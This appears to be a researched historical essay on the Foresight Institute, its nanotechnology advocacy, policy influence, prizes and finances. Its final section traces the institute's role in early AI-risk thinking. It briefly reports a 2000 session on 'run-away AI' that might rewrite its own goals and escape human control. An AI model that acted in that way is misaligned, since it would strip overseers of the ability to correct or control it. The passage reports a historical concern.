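# The Foresight Institute's influence and track record, 1986 to 2026

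## What is the Foresight Institute, and how has it changed since 1986?

The Foresight Institute is a small American nonprofit organisation that promotes, and lately also funds, research on emerging technologies. Christine Peterson, K. Eric Drexler and James C. Bennett founded it in Palo Alto, California, in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology, meaning machines that would build things molecule by molecule. The institute became known for its conferences and for the Feynman Prize, an award for nanotechnology research. It is now headquartered in San Francisco, with a second hub in Berlin, and its programmes cover artificial intelligence (AI), neurotechnology and longevity as well as nanotechnology.

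The institute's activities are fairly easy to establish, but its influence is much harder to determine because it has never been large, its founders were active and well known in their own right, and other people might have done much of the same work anyway.

### Roots in the space movement

Drexler and Peterson came to Foresight from the L5 Society, a group that campaigned for human settlement in space. L5 grew out of the ideas of Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who proposed large inhabited stations in orbit. Its name refers to a point of gravitational balance in the Earth–Moon system where such a station might sit. Drexler, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became O'Neill's first research assistant on space colonies. In a history of the space movement, *Reaching for the High Frontier*, Michaud (1986) counted him among L5's most active board members.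 Peterson was the society's secretary and chapters coordinator. In 1979 the two briefed congressional staff on the case against the Moon treaty, a United Nations agreement that L5 feared would discourage private mining in space.

Drexler was interested in ultrathin metal films for solar sails, which are thin reflecting sheets that sunlight pushes along. According to Distillations' *A Future without Limits*, a review of Patrick McCray's book *The Visioneers*, this interest led him to think about new ways of making things. In 1981 he published a technical paper on building with molecular machines. *Engines of Creation*, his popular book on the subject, came out in the spring of 1986, and Foresight was founded at the same time to advance the book's themes.

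Many of the early members came from L5 and wanted a smaller group focused on nanotechnology. One of the Foresight Institute's advisers, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, had chaired L5's board in 1984. *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), an early newsletter, lists him as an adviser alongside Stewart Brand, the creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who supervised Drexler's doctorate.

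### Assemblers, grey goo and two meanings of nanotechnology

Molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of large products by machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Ordinary methods such as casting and machining handle atoms in bulk. Drexler's machine would instead hold a reactive fragment of a few atoms, bring it to a chosen spot on the workpiece at a chosen angle, let it bond there, and repeat. Living cells already contain molecular machines that build complicated things, and Drexler took them as evidence that the general idea could work. His 1981 proposal was to start with proteins. Engineers would redesign them to do the positioning, use them to make better tools, and after several generations arrive at machines able to build almost any stable structure.

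He called such a machine an assembler. If an assembler can build nearly anything, it can presumably build another assembler, and thirty rounds of doubling would turn one machine into about a billion. Copying on that scale would let tiny machines make large objects at a reasonable cost. It is also the basis of the grey goo scenario in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, in which self-replicating machines consume the Earth's resources.

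Drexler later replaced the swarm with a sealed device about the size of a microwave oven, often called a nanofactory. It would turn industrial chemicals into finished goods, and nothing in it would need to survive or multiply outside. By then the image of the swarm had already hurt his proposal. *Part I* of the Foresight Institute's official history acknowledges that grey goo was a "major impediment" to getting many scientists to take the proposal seriously. Nobody has yet built an assembler or a nanofactory.

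In today's broad sense, nanotechnology means any work with matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Most of it is materials science and electronic devices. A sunscreen particle 50 nanometres across qualifies, even though no machine placed its atoms one by one. The broad sense has a reasonable claim to the word, since the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for precision machining. Foresight was already defending its narrower meaning in November 1987, after a British trade journal defined the field by size alone. It was still doing so in January 2004, when Peterson complained in a press release from Foresight Institute (2004) that a California state report on nanotechnology had left out systems of molecular machines.

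This dispute over a word affects any verdict on the institute. The broad field has grown enormously, but the founders were working toward a different outcome, and some of that growth drew attention away from it.

### From conferences to grants

Foresight's first two decades centred on meetings. Its first conference opened in October 1989, ten days after an earthquake forced the organisers to move it from Stanford to a Palo Alto hotel. About 150 people came. In 1991 Foresight created a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, with money from the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Drexler became a research fellow there, while Foresight concentrated on public education and bringing people together.

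The conferences changed character as they grew. More than half the talks at the first one dealt with policy, computation theory, social consequences or Drexler's own ideas, according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999). The November 1998 conference drew about 300 people, over 120 of them from university or government laboratories, and a Nobel laureate gave the keynote. Foresight also held smaller weekend gatherings for its committed supporters.

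In August 2004 Scott Mize, a technology entrepreneur, replaced Peterson as president, and Peterson stayed on as vice president for policy. In its announcement, Foresight Institute (2004) said that gifts from benefactors had made expansion possible. The New Atlantis, an outside journal, also noted the change in its *Notes & Briefs* and called Foresight "the premiere nanotechnology organization". In May 2005 Foresight became the Foresight Nanotech Institute. Mize said in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Nanotech Institute Adopts New Mission* (2005) that it had "largely succeeded in its original mission" of educating policymakers and the public. It would now concentrate on nearer-term uses of nanotechnology, such as clean energy and clean water.

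Drexler left the leadership around this time, probably between spring 2003 and autumn 2005. McCullagh (2003), in *Eric Drexler on nanotechnology warnings, "nightmare dreams"*, passed on a notice from April 2003 in which Foresight still called him its chairman. In August 2005 he became chief technical adviser to Nanorex, a software company, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanorex names Drexler advisor* (2005). Two months later, Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend, Participating Members Only* (2005) listed him under that title and as Foresight's founder, with no current office. His exit may be connected to the turn to near-term uses, but that is a guess. He kept some ties to the institute. In *What does Eric Drexler think about the Foresight Institute?*, an online exchange, its present head, Allison Duettmann, mentioned his talks at more recent Foresight workshops.

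In practice, the institute used the narrower name for less than four years. By February 2009 it was calling itself the Foresight Institute again, in its *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009). Hall, a computer scientist who wrote about machine ethics, became president with a brief to expand the institute's subjects to include AI and biotechnology.

In the lean decade that followed, Foresight kept awarding its prizes, and from 2014 it ran small two-and-a-half-day workshops on subjects such as energy, medicine and AI for scientific research. It added a fellowship programme in 2017. Duettmann, who is listed as research director in the 2019 tax return, became president in 2020 and later chief executive. Under her, the institute began making grants and opened its AI Nodes, hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Peterson and Bennett still sit on its oversight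 board.

Foresight's leaders present the current programme as a return to its beginnings. Foresight Institute's *40 Years of Foresight*, an anniversary film released in 2026, comes with the claim that the group took up machine intelligence, radical life extension and brain-computer interfaces in 1986, along with molecular nanotechnology. Early evidence partly supports this. The reference entry *Kim Eric Drexler* preserves Drexler's early statement of the institute's purpose, which mentions AI and large-scale space development alongside nanotechnology, but not brain-computer interfaces. The 1988 newsletter also announced an article on AI for the next issue. AI was therefore an early interest, though it came a distant second to nanotechnology for most of the institute's history.

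### Money and scale

US nonprofits report their finances each year on a tax return called Form 990. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* gives figures from these returns for 2010 onwards.

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2010 | $136,880 | $131,233 |
| 2015 | $173,114 | $255,901 |
| 2020 | $501,957 | $402,505 |
| 2021 | $1,599,886 | $1,048,841 |
| 2023 | $3,557,013 | $2,623,084 |
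| 2024 | $9,356,634 | $3,749,519 |

Revenue did not rise quite as smoothly as it appears to in the table. It jumped to $814,135 in 2013, nearly all of it from donations, then fell back, and Foresight ran deficits for the next three years. The 2024 return was still the newest on Foresight's website in mid-2026, so the table has no 2025 figure.

Spending is the better guide to what the institute could do in a given year. In 2024 it took in $5.6 million more than it spent, and its net assets almost tripled, to $8.9 million. It still spent more that year than the total of about $3.4 million it spent from 2010 to 2020. In 2013 the only pay it reported on its tax return was $10,000, to Peterson.

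An organisation of that size cannot equip a laboratory or sustain a serious lobbying operation. The Washington lawyer whom L5 hired in 1979 to fight the Moon treaty put the cost of that campaign at about $100,000, which is most of what Foresight spent in 2010. If the institute had large effects before 2021, they must have come through cheap activities, such as introducing people to each other, naming an idea and hosting meetings about it, or drawing attention to work that others paid for. Such activities can matter a great deal, but they leave few traces, and everyone else involved can claim the same result.

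The table doesn't cover the years before 2010, when Foresight was most prominent in nanotechnology, because ProPublica has no extracted figures for them. The institute had about 1,000 members in the 1990s. By comparison, L5 had about 9,500 members in 1984 and a budget of roughly a third of a million dollars. The donations behind Foresight's 2004 expansion suggest that it was better off then than in 2010, but they are little evidence that it was large.

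Since 2021, the institute has had millions of dollars a year, so it can now pay for work directly. Each grant at least provides a recipient and a result to examine.

### Three tests of influence

A claim that Foresight caused something should pass three tests. The first is that someone outside Foresight has documented the event. Members of small campaigning groups tend to overrate their group's influence, usually in good faith. The L5 Society's leaders believed they had played an important supporting part in saving a Jupiter probe from budget cuts in 1977, but most of the congressional staff and officials Michaud interviewed thought the society's influence was "marginal at best".

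The 1989 conference shows how the test applies to Foresight. MIT Technology Review independently confirms the date and attendance. The larger claim, that the conference started a field, appears in Foresight's own anniversary essay, *1989: The Conference That Started a Field*. Five of the essay's seven listed sources are Foresight documents, and its most flattering verdict comes from Peter Schwartz of the Global Business Network, which co-sponsored the meeting. Foresight is also collecting stories from its fellows, grantees and prize winners for a fortieth-anniversary impact report. These stories may be valuable as leads, but people Foresight didn't help are unlikely to submit one.

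The second test is whether the credit belongs to the institute or to a founder acting alone. *Engines of Creation* is the standard case. Drexler wrote it before Foresight existed, so he deserves the credit for the readers it drew to nanotechnology. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and later Drexler's best-known critic, told MIT Technology Review that Drexler "had a tremendous effect on the field through his books". It would be a mistake to count that effect among the institute's achievements.

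The two are often hard to separate. *My Visit to the Foresight Institute*, a researcher's account of looking through Foresight's storage boxes, describes two tightly packed drawers of press clippings going back to 1986. The clippings mentioned nanotechnology, Foresight or Drexler, so counting them would not separate the three. Credit for the phrase "open source", for software whose code anyone may use and change, is also hard to assign. Peterson proposed it in 1998, and other people spread it. Foresight now includes it among its anniversary stories because the idea came up around weekly meetings at its office, but the institute can fairly claim credit only for providing the space.

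The third test is what would probably have happened without Foresight. The Moon treaty is a useful example, especially because Drexler and Peterson took part in the campaign against it. L5 campaigned, the State Department suspended action on signing, and the society's leaders celebrated a victory. Michaud concluded that members of Congress had objected mainly because they feared a precedent for seabed mining, and that the treaty had little organised support. "L-5 was the tail on a very large dog," as one early activist put it. But L5 had also hired the lobbyist who first alerted Congress. Without the society the treaty might well have failed anyway, only later or more quietly, and a change in timing would still count as an effect.

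Laboratory science was the main driver of nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's own official history lists a 1988 milestone in protein design, and the IBM logo that researchers spelled out in 35 xenon atoms in 1989, among the advances that led to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme of 2000. That work would have gone ahead without the institute's conferences.

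## Did Foresight change nanotechnology policy and research?

Foresight helped shape how politicians talked about nanotechnology but had little effect on what the government funded. Its clearest success in Congress came in May 2003, when the House of Representatives approved a study of molecular manufacturing, but the study was dropped from the bill by the end of the year. Foresight's effect on research is harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from a prize that often went to already well-established scientists.

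### The case for influence

The first conference, in October 1989, brought together laboratory scientists and people who wanted to discuss nanotechnology's consequences. According to the Foresight Institute, Tracy Handel of DuPont presented a protein designed from scratch, Federico Capasso of AT&T Bell Labs described quantum transistors, and John Foster of IBM showed how to pin single molecules to a surface. Drexler outlined an assembler that would position its parts with a standard deviation below 0.04 nanometres, roughly a quarter of the length of a carbon-carbon bond. Other speakers discussed economics, life extension and the control of self-replicating systems.

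One participant described the audience as "quality people who wouldn't otherwise meet each other easily". Bringing them together is a believable but modest benefit. The scientists brought results that their employers had already paid for, and there is no good evidence that the meeting started a new line of research.

In the summer of 1992, Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, days before Bill Clinton announced Gore as his running mate. Gore seems to have known the subject. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* quotes him calling molecular nanotechnology "a brand new approach to fabrication, to manufacturing". The Charlotte weekly Creative Loafing reports that Gore said, "I can't remember a panel that I have found more interesting," and that the media ignored the testimony.

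Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation formally proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) to the White House in 1999, and Clinton announced it in 2000. Gore was vice-president at the time, but the hearing had taken place eight years earlier, which makes a direct link doubtful. The hearing may have made Gore more receptive. If so, most of the credit belongs to Drexler and his books.

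There is much better evidence that Drexler spread the idea of nanotechnology. MIT Technology Review credits him with bringing both the word and the field to public attention, and Smalley wrote in 2003 that Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* had triggered his own interest. The book may also have revived interest in the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on manipulating matter at very small scales, which people now often treat as the field's founding moment. The anthropologist Chris Toumey found that scientists rarely cited the lecture until the early 1990s, after Drexler had made nanotechnology a popular subject.

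Foresight helped promote Feynman as the founder of nanotechnology by reprinting his lecture in its conference proceedings and naming its prize after him. Clinton later announced the NNI at Caltech, where Feynman had given the lecture. Foresight may have helped give officials a founder they found easier to cite than Drexler.

Peterson's appearance before Congress had a more tangible result. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the House Committee on Science's record of a hearing on 9 April 2003, lists her as a witness for Foresight. Her written testimony, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), called for "a basic feasibility review" in which supporters and critics would present their technical cases to a group of unbiased physicists. She argued that until someone settled whether the technology was possible, nobody could run a funded research project or study its social effects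 properly.

Three weeks later the committee added such a study to its nanotechnology bill. The House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) records that Representative Wu proposed the amendment and that it passed by voice vote. The timing suggests that Peterson's request mattered, but the idea could also have come from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who shared much of Drexler's outlook and testified at the same hearing.

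### Where the money went

Drexler came to believe that the people who won the funding had deliberately pushed his idea out of the field. In *Nanotechnology* (2004), he argued that leaders of a funding coalition had narrowed the meaning of "nanotechnology" because they feared that public concern about the dangers would interfere with research money. Regis's profile of him for Wired, *The incredible shrinking man* (2004), similarly described him as the godfather of nanotechnology whom big science had "shoved aside".

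This has some merit, but Drexler never had exclusive use of the word "nanotechnology". According to a 1990 critique in Whole Earth Review, the head of Cornell's nanofabrication centre used it for chip-making techniques, while a chemist at MIT applied it to the synthesis of organic molecules. Both men were describing work that laboratories could already do. When a large research budget became available a decade later, they and people like them were in a position to spend it.

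The government's funding request for the NNI grew from $464 million in fiscal year 2001 to $849 million in 2004. The final act authorised about $3.7 billion across five agencies for 2005 to 2008. Most of the applications in the House Committee on Science's report were things like computer chips, disk drives, sunscreens and cancer treatments.

The New Atlantis argued in 2004 that politicians had voted for this money because they believed in Drexler's version of nanotechnology. It quoted a Texas congressman who looked forward to "an age of self-replication". A later New Atlantis article complained that virtually all the money had gone to "far more mundane nanoscale research".

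The second claim is more convincing than the first. Politicians often use grand language when they support a popular bill, and the committee had plenty of commercial reasons to support this one. Drexler's imagery probably made it easier to win support for nanotechnology, but it is unclear whether it increased the budget.

### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Smalley made the best-known scientific case against molecular manufacturing. Scientific American published it in September 2001, in the same issue as Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*.

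Smalley calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place one mole of them, which for carbon is 12 grams. The method could therefore be useful only if assemblers could replicate themselves, and he gave two reasons for thinking they could not. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. Many neighbouring atoms move together in a chemical reaction, and he thought an assembler would need a separate arm to control each one. Because the arms would also be made of atoms, they would not all fit in a space about a nanometre across. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, that an atom would often bond to the arm carrying it and fail to come off in the right place.

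Drexler and several colleagues replied later that year. They pointed out that many reactions need only two partners, so a machine could fix one to a surface and bring up the other on the end of a single tool, without gripping every nearby atom. They accepted that some tools would stick, but saw no reason why all would. Their best example was the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in every living cell, which has neither problem. They also objected to the speed Smalley assumed, which was a thousand times faster than the roughly one million placements a second Drexler had assumed in his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992).

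Drexler followed this with two open letters, and in December 2003 Chemical & Engineering News printed an exchange between him and Smalley. Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he raised a better objection. He said that the enzymes we know of work in water and that water-based biology can't make steel or a silicon crystal, and he asked what kind of chemistry a dry assembler would use. Drexler answered that it would need no enzymes, because mechanical control would keep reactive molecules apart until the machine brought them together in the right position. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong product, and he ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

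The ribosome shows that Smalley's original claim of impossibility was too strong, but it doesn't show that a dry machine could build a wide range of hard materials. Drexler had detailed calculations to support that idea but no working example. The two men couldn't settle the argument by letter because it needed experiments.

### How the 2003 act changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* included a section headed "Study on molecular manufacturing", which called for a review close to what Peterson had asked for. Reviewers were to identify the main technical barriers and try to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If so, they would also estimate when it might work on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda.

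The version that became law on 3 December was much narrower. The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) called instead for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In this process, molecules settle into a structure without a machine to place them, as when ice crystals form. The New Atlantis pointed out that scientists had already achieved this, so the study would address a question that had been answered.

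Congress did keep a second study, on responsible development, which covered the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence and whether the country needed safety guidelines for self-replicating machines. The law no longer required a direct assessment of whether anyone could build such machines.

Lobbying probably explains the change. Nathan Tinker, an executive at the industry group NanoBusiness Alliance, told a columnist for Semiconductor Digest (*Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?*, 2004) that Alliance leaders had spoken to Senator John McCain's staff. They had said that the House study was a problem and that the government should concentrate on technologies with market potential in the next 15 years or so. Tinker said people were talking about a cost of $5 million, and he doubted the study would teach anyone anything new. The columnist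 thought the original wording looked like Foresight's work.

The alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, publicly mocked the idea that a cabal had removed the study. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reproduced his explanation that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". That is hard to reconcile with the House having passed the study a few months earlier. Tinker had no obvious reason to invent a meeting that embarrassed his own side. There is no account from McCain's office, so the senator's staff may already have wanted the change.

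The exchange in Chemical & Engineering News can't have been the cause, because it appeared on 1 December, after the House had debated the final bill. Smalley's earlier attacks could have played a part.

### The 2006 review and the Royal Society

The narrower wording mattered less than Foresight's supporters had feared. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the review the act required, quickly concluded that self-assembly was feasible for making materials and simple devices. Its committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex things from many components with molecular precision.

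The committee reasoned that simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If each join fails once in a million tries, a device with a thousand joins would come out right 99.9% of the time, but one with ten million would do so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Anything very complex therefore needs a more controlled process, which is why the committee returned to proposals like Drexler's.

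The committee's report gave Drexler's proposed machines about four pages. It said that to make large objects, the machines would need to make very few errors, work very fast and waste almost no energy. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), notes that the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But the committee concluded that the performance of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

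Foresight announced this result under the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The headline is accurate but a little generous, because the committee wanted experiments to find out how far the idea could go and did not propose a programme to build an assembler. The lack of a specific flaw is weaker support than it sounds, because much of Drexler's case depended on steps that nobody had tried in a laboratory, which left reviewers few results to check it against.

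The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had been much more dismissive in 2004. It reported that published research offered "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines". Open Philanthropy found this judgement thinly supported. Only two pages of the report dealt with the subject, and they relied on the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper that Drexler co-wrote and the opinion of a Harvard chemist.

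Open Philanthropy's own interviews are probably a fairer guide to informed opinion. The people it spoke to generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. The physicist Philip Moriarty doubted it would work for more than a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, could not see how engineers would get from soft, biological machines to the hard ones Drexler wanted, but could not rule it out.

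### The 2007 roadmap

Foresight also tried to set a research agenda itself. It wrote the technology roadmap *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) with Battelle, a research organisation that helps run several US national laboratories. The Waitt Family Foundation and Sun Microsystems funded the roadmap through grants to Foresight, and three national laboratories hosted the working groups. The steering committee included prominent scientists such as Nadrian Seeman, who founded the field of building structures out of DNA, and the chemists Fraser Stoddart and Charles Lieber.

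The roadmap recommended making atomic precision a criterion for funding and developing better design software. It also called for microscope tips that could pick up molecules and place them in known positions. Another route would use DNA frameworks to hold proteins and other components in place. The roadmap was much more practical than *Engines of Creation*, and it shows that Foresight could still bring mainstream researchers together four years after its defeat in Congress. Their participation was not an official endorsement, since a notice at the front described the contents as personal opinions.

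Little followed from the roadmap, and no large national effort appeared. The most direct follow-up was a small programme on atomically precise manufacturing at the US Department of Energy, which David Forrest, a contributor to the roadmap, later ran. Eight years after the roadmap, Open Philanthropy found that universities gave atomically precise manufacturing little explicit attention, although research on DNA structures and on moving atoms with microscopes was active. Both fields predated the roadmap, and researchers had other reasons to pursue them.

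### The Feynman Prize

Foresight's Feynman Prize has a better reputation than its policy work. Two winners later received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry: Fraser Stoddart (Feynman 2007, Nobel 2016) and David Baker (Feynman 2004, Nobel 2024).

Baker was the more impressive pick. Foresight honoured him and Brian Kuhlman for RosettaDesign, software that starts with a desired protein shape and works out a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. A year before the award, they had used it to design a protein with a shape unknown in nature, which the Nobel committee cited two decades later. Foresight had good reason to notice this work early, because Drexler's 1981 proposal had made protein design the first step towards molecular machines. Stoddart was a much safer choice, because he was already one of the best-known chemists in the world and sat on the steering committee of Foresight's roadmap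 the year Foresight honoured him.

Of the 83 people who received the Feynman Prize from 1993 to 2025, about one in forty later won a Nobel. Foresight also chose Seeman early, in 1995, fifteen years before he shared the Kavli Prize, a major international award for nanoscience. Some choices came late. The 2006 federal review described work by Joseph Lyding and Saw Wai Hla on controlling individual atoms and molecules, but Foresight did not honour Lyding until 2014 or Hla until 2024. Ben Feringa received his Feynman Prize in 2025, nine years after he shared the Nobel with Stoddart.

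The sociologists Anne Marcovich and Terry Shinn studied the prize's winners from 1993 to 2007 and judged them reasonably representative of notable research in the areas it covers. They later wrote that the prize had raised awareness of nanotechnology and influenced its direction. The first finding is evidence of the prize's quality, but it can't show that Foresight spotted talent early, because a prize given only to established stars could look just as representative. Testing that would require comparing the winners with scientists of similar standing in the same year, which nobody seems to have done. Former winners and other academics do most of the choosing, so they deserve some of the credit for good picks.

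The prize may have helped Foresight more than it helped the winners, because it gave a small institute whose central idea many scientists distrusted a reason to contact leading researchers every year. Four of the 17 members of the roadmap's steering committee had won the Feynman Prize by the end of 2007.

### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Foresight also offers a $250,000 Grand Prize, announced in 1995, to whoever first builds two devices. One is a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and can position things precisely. The other is a calculating device, half that width, that can add two 8-bit numbers. Foresight has not announced a winner.

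In its anniversary essay, the Foresight Institute says that the world has caught up with the first part of Drexler's vision, building and observing things at the molecular scale. The second part, machines that make more machines, made the proposal revolutionary, and the institute calls it "the frontier".

Peterson told Congress in 2003 that a large, focused project might reach molecular manufacturing in 10 to 15 years. In 2015 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, told Open Philanthropy that reaching it might take less than a decade with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Both periods have passed, but neither forecast was really tested because nobody funded a project on that scale.

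## Did Foresight help make AI risk a serious concern?

Arguments about the dangers of assemblers later shaped how people thought about AI. Foresight probably helped AI risk become a serious concern somewhat earlier than it otherwise would have, more by introducing people who thought about powerful technology to people with money than through its own ideas. The size of Foresight's effect is uncertain because many of the thinkers already knew each other online.

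### From replicators to existential risk

The main worry was the grey goo scenario from *Engines of Creation*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's warning that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler treated thinking machines as a comparable danger. He expected AI to do engineering design far faster than people can, which would leave less time to prepare for replicators. He also feared that a government with such machines would no longer need its citizens' labour, and so would have less reason to treat them well.

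The institute's own contribution was a set of safety rules for nanotechnology. In February 1999 Foresight and its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a workshop in Monterey, California. Foresight's three founders took part, along with the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Foresight released the first public version on 14 June 2000, according to its *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

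The central rule in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could make a machine depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped. They could also broadcast its building instructions from outside, so that it could not copy itself without the signal. If a machine did carry its own blueprint, designers should encrypt the blueprint so that a single copying error would scramble all of it. A mutated machine would then be useless, so replicators could not evolve.

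The group wanted compliance to be voluntary and did not endorse a treaty. It argued that if 99.99% of developers obeyed a ban, the technology would end up with the 0.01% who ignored it. Its model was the US government's rules for recombinant DNA research, which privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. The comparison is a bit hopeful, because nobody in 2000 had a replicator, while biologists in the 1970s already had a working technique and could see what the rules applied to.

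Foresight wanted the organisations that funded nanotechnology research to adopt the guidelines. The start-up Zyvex supported them, and its chief executive suggested that funding agencies should require a pledge to follow them. Reynolds devoted a section of his article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology to them. But two Zyvex scientists had helped prepare the guidelines and Reynolds had attended the workshop, so neither example is much evidence of outside uptake. By 2006, Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the sister institute, had turned the guidelines into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5. He admitted in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that open talk of long-term risks and regulation had made it difficult to get them accepted.

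In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the same dangers to a much larger audience with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) describes his remedy as refraining from developing such technology at all, and names Foresight among the groups that formed to deal with these issues.

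Foresight deserves little credit for Joy's essay. Joy had spoken at its 1989 conference and knew Drexler's work, but he said his alarm dated from a conversation with Ray Kurzweil at a different conference in autumn 1998. The debate that followed also took place outside Foresight. In *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, Engelbart (2000) passed on a notice of a Stanford symposium where Merkle was one of several speakers, along with Joy, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

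Joy's essay had a clearer effect on Foresight. The workshop participants were still debating whether their guidelines were ready for wide publication when the essay appeared, and they published them two months later. In May Joy joined a Foresight session on the draft and suggested using insurance requirements to give developers a financial reason to comply. Jacobstein added the idea to the next version.

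Foresight's influence is easiest to see in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined existential risks as those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He listed the ways this could happen suddenly, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war, and badly programmed superintelligence came fourth.

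Three of the 104 references in Bostrom's paper are to Drexler, and five are to Foresight's publications or papers from its conferences. Some matter to the argument. Bostrom cited the guidelines as a source on ways to prevent accidents, and a conference paper by Mark Gubrud for the claim that molecular manufacturing would encourage arms races and first strikes.

Bostrom also tried out the paper on a Foresight audience, whom he thanked in the published version. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015) dates the talk to Foresight's gathering of 20–22 April 2001. He would almost certainly have written the paper without Foresight. He had published on superintelligence in 1998, and he mentioned in a mailing-list post, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2001), that he would give the same paper at a conference in Berlin.

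### The gatherings of 2000

Foresight held a members' weekend called "Confronting Singularity" in Palo Alto on 19–21 May 2000. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people begin to change the world too quickly for anyone to predict. Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000) shows that the organisers planned for 200 people.

Some of the sessions would fit into an AI safety conference today. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists one on "run-away AI", led by the AI developer Peter Voss. In his briefing, Voss assumed that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 30 years and could redesign itself and change its own goals. He found it "hard to see how we could possibly contain, control, or outsmart it", and asked whether anyone could predict or guide what it would want. J. Storrs Hall, later Foresight's president,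 had a session on whether people could build machines that wanted to behave ethically. He later thanked participants for discussing a draft of his paper "Ethics for Machines", which Drexler recommended on Foresight's website.

AI was still a small part of the weekend. The programme had more than 60 topics, including patents, space travel and wireless internet in Tonga. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur who wanted to speed up the singularity, wrote a week later in *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference* (2000) that the event had been great for networking and funding but had taught him little. He was disappointed that Foresight still seemed to care only about nanotechnology, and he had met very few people who shared his goal.

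Two months later Atkins co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Sabine Stoeckel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI safety. The timing suggests a link to the gathering but does not establish one. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000 and notes that Yudkowsky had "rushed out" a new version of his paper "Coding a Transhuman AI" for the gathering. The paper, which he announced on the Foresight Institute's website, discussed how to build a general intelligence that could rewrite its own code.

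But the plan for an institute was older. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked a mailing list in September 1999 how such organisations got started, who first funded them and what their charters contained. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted publicly on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed creating his own institution. He had also already met Atkins on the Extropian mailing list, a forum for technological optimists with a strong libertarian streak, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of an early Wikipedia article.

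The gathering may have helped in smaller ways. It gave Yudkowsky a deadline for a paper that changed his thinking about how to build AI, and it put him and Atkins in the same place shortly before they founded the institute. But Atkins's review does not mention a new organisation, and they would probably have started one without the gathering. Foresight was more useful to them as an example of how a few people with an unusual cause could set up a nonprofit.

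The Extropian list and its offshoots make it harder to credit Foresight with creating the wider network. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson edited an online debate about the singularity, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and its invitation list already included Bostrom, Drexler, Minsky and Yudkowsky. In *extropian sociality* (2000), the novelist Damien Broderick described the May gathering and was pleased to have met people he knew from the Extropian list, including "Eli, finally".

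Foresight's events also drew people with money and positions in industry. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) includes photographs of Joy and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, and the programme listed Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, for a session on private digital currency.

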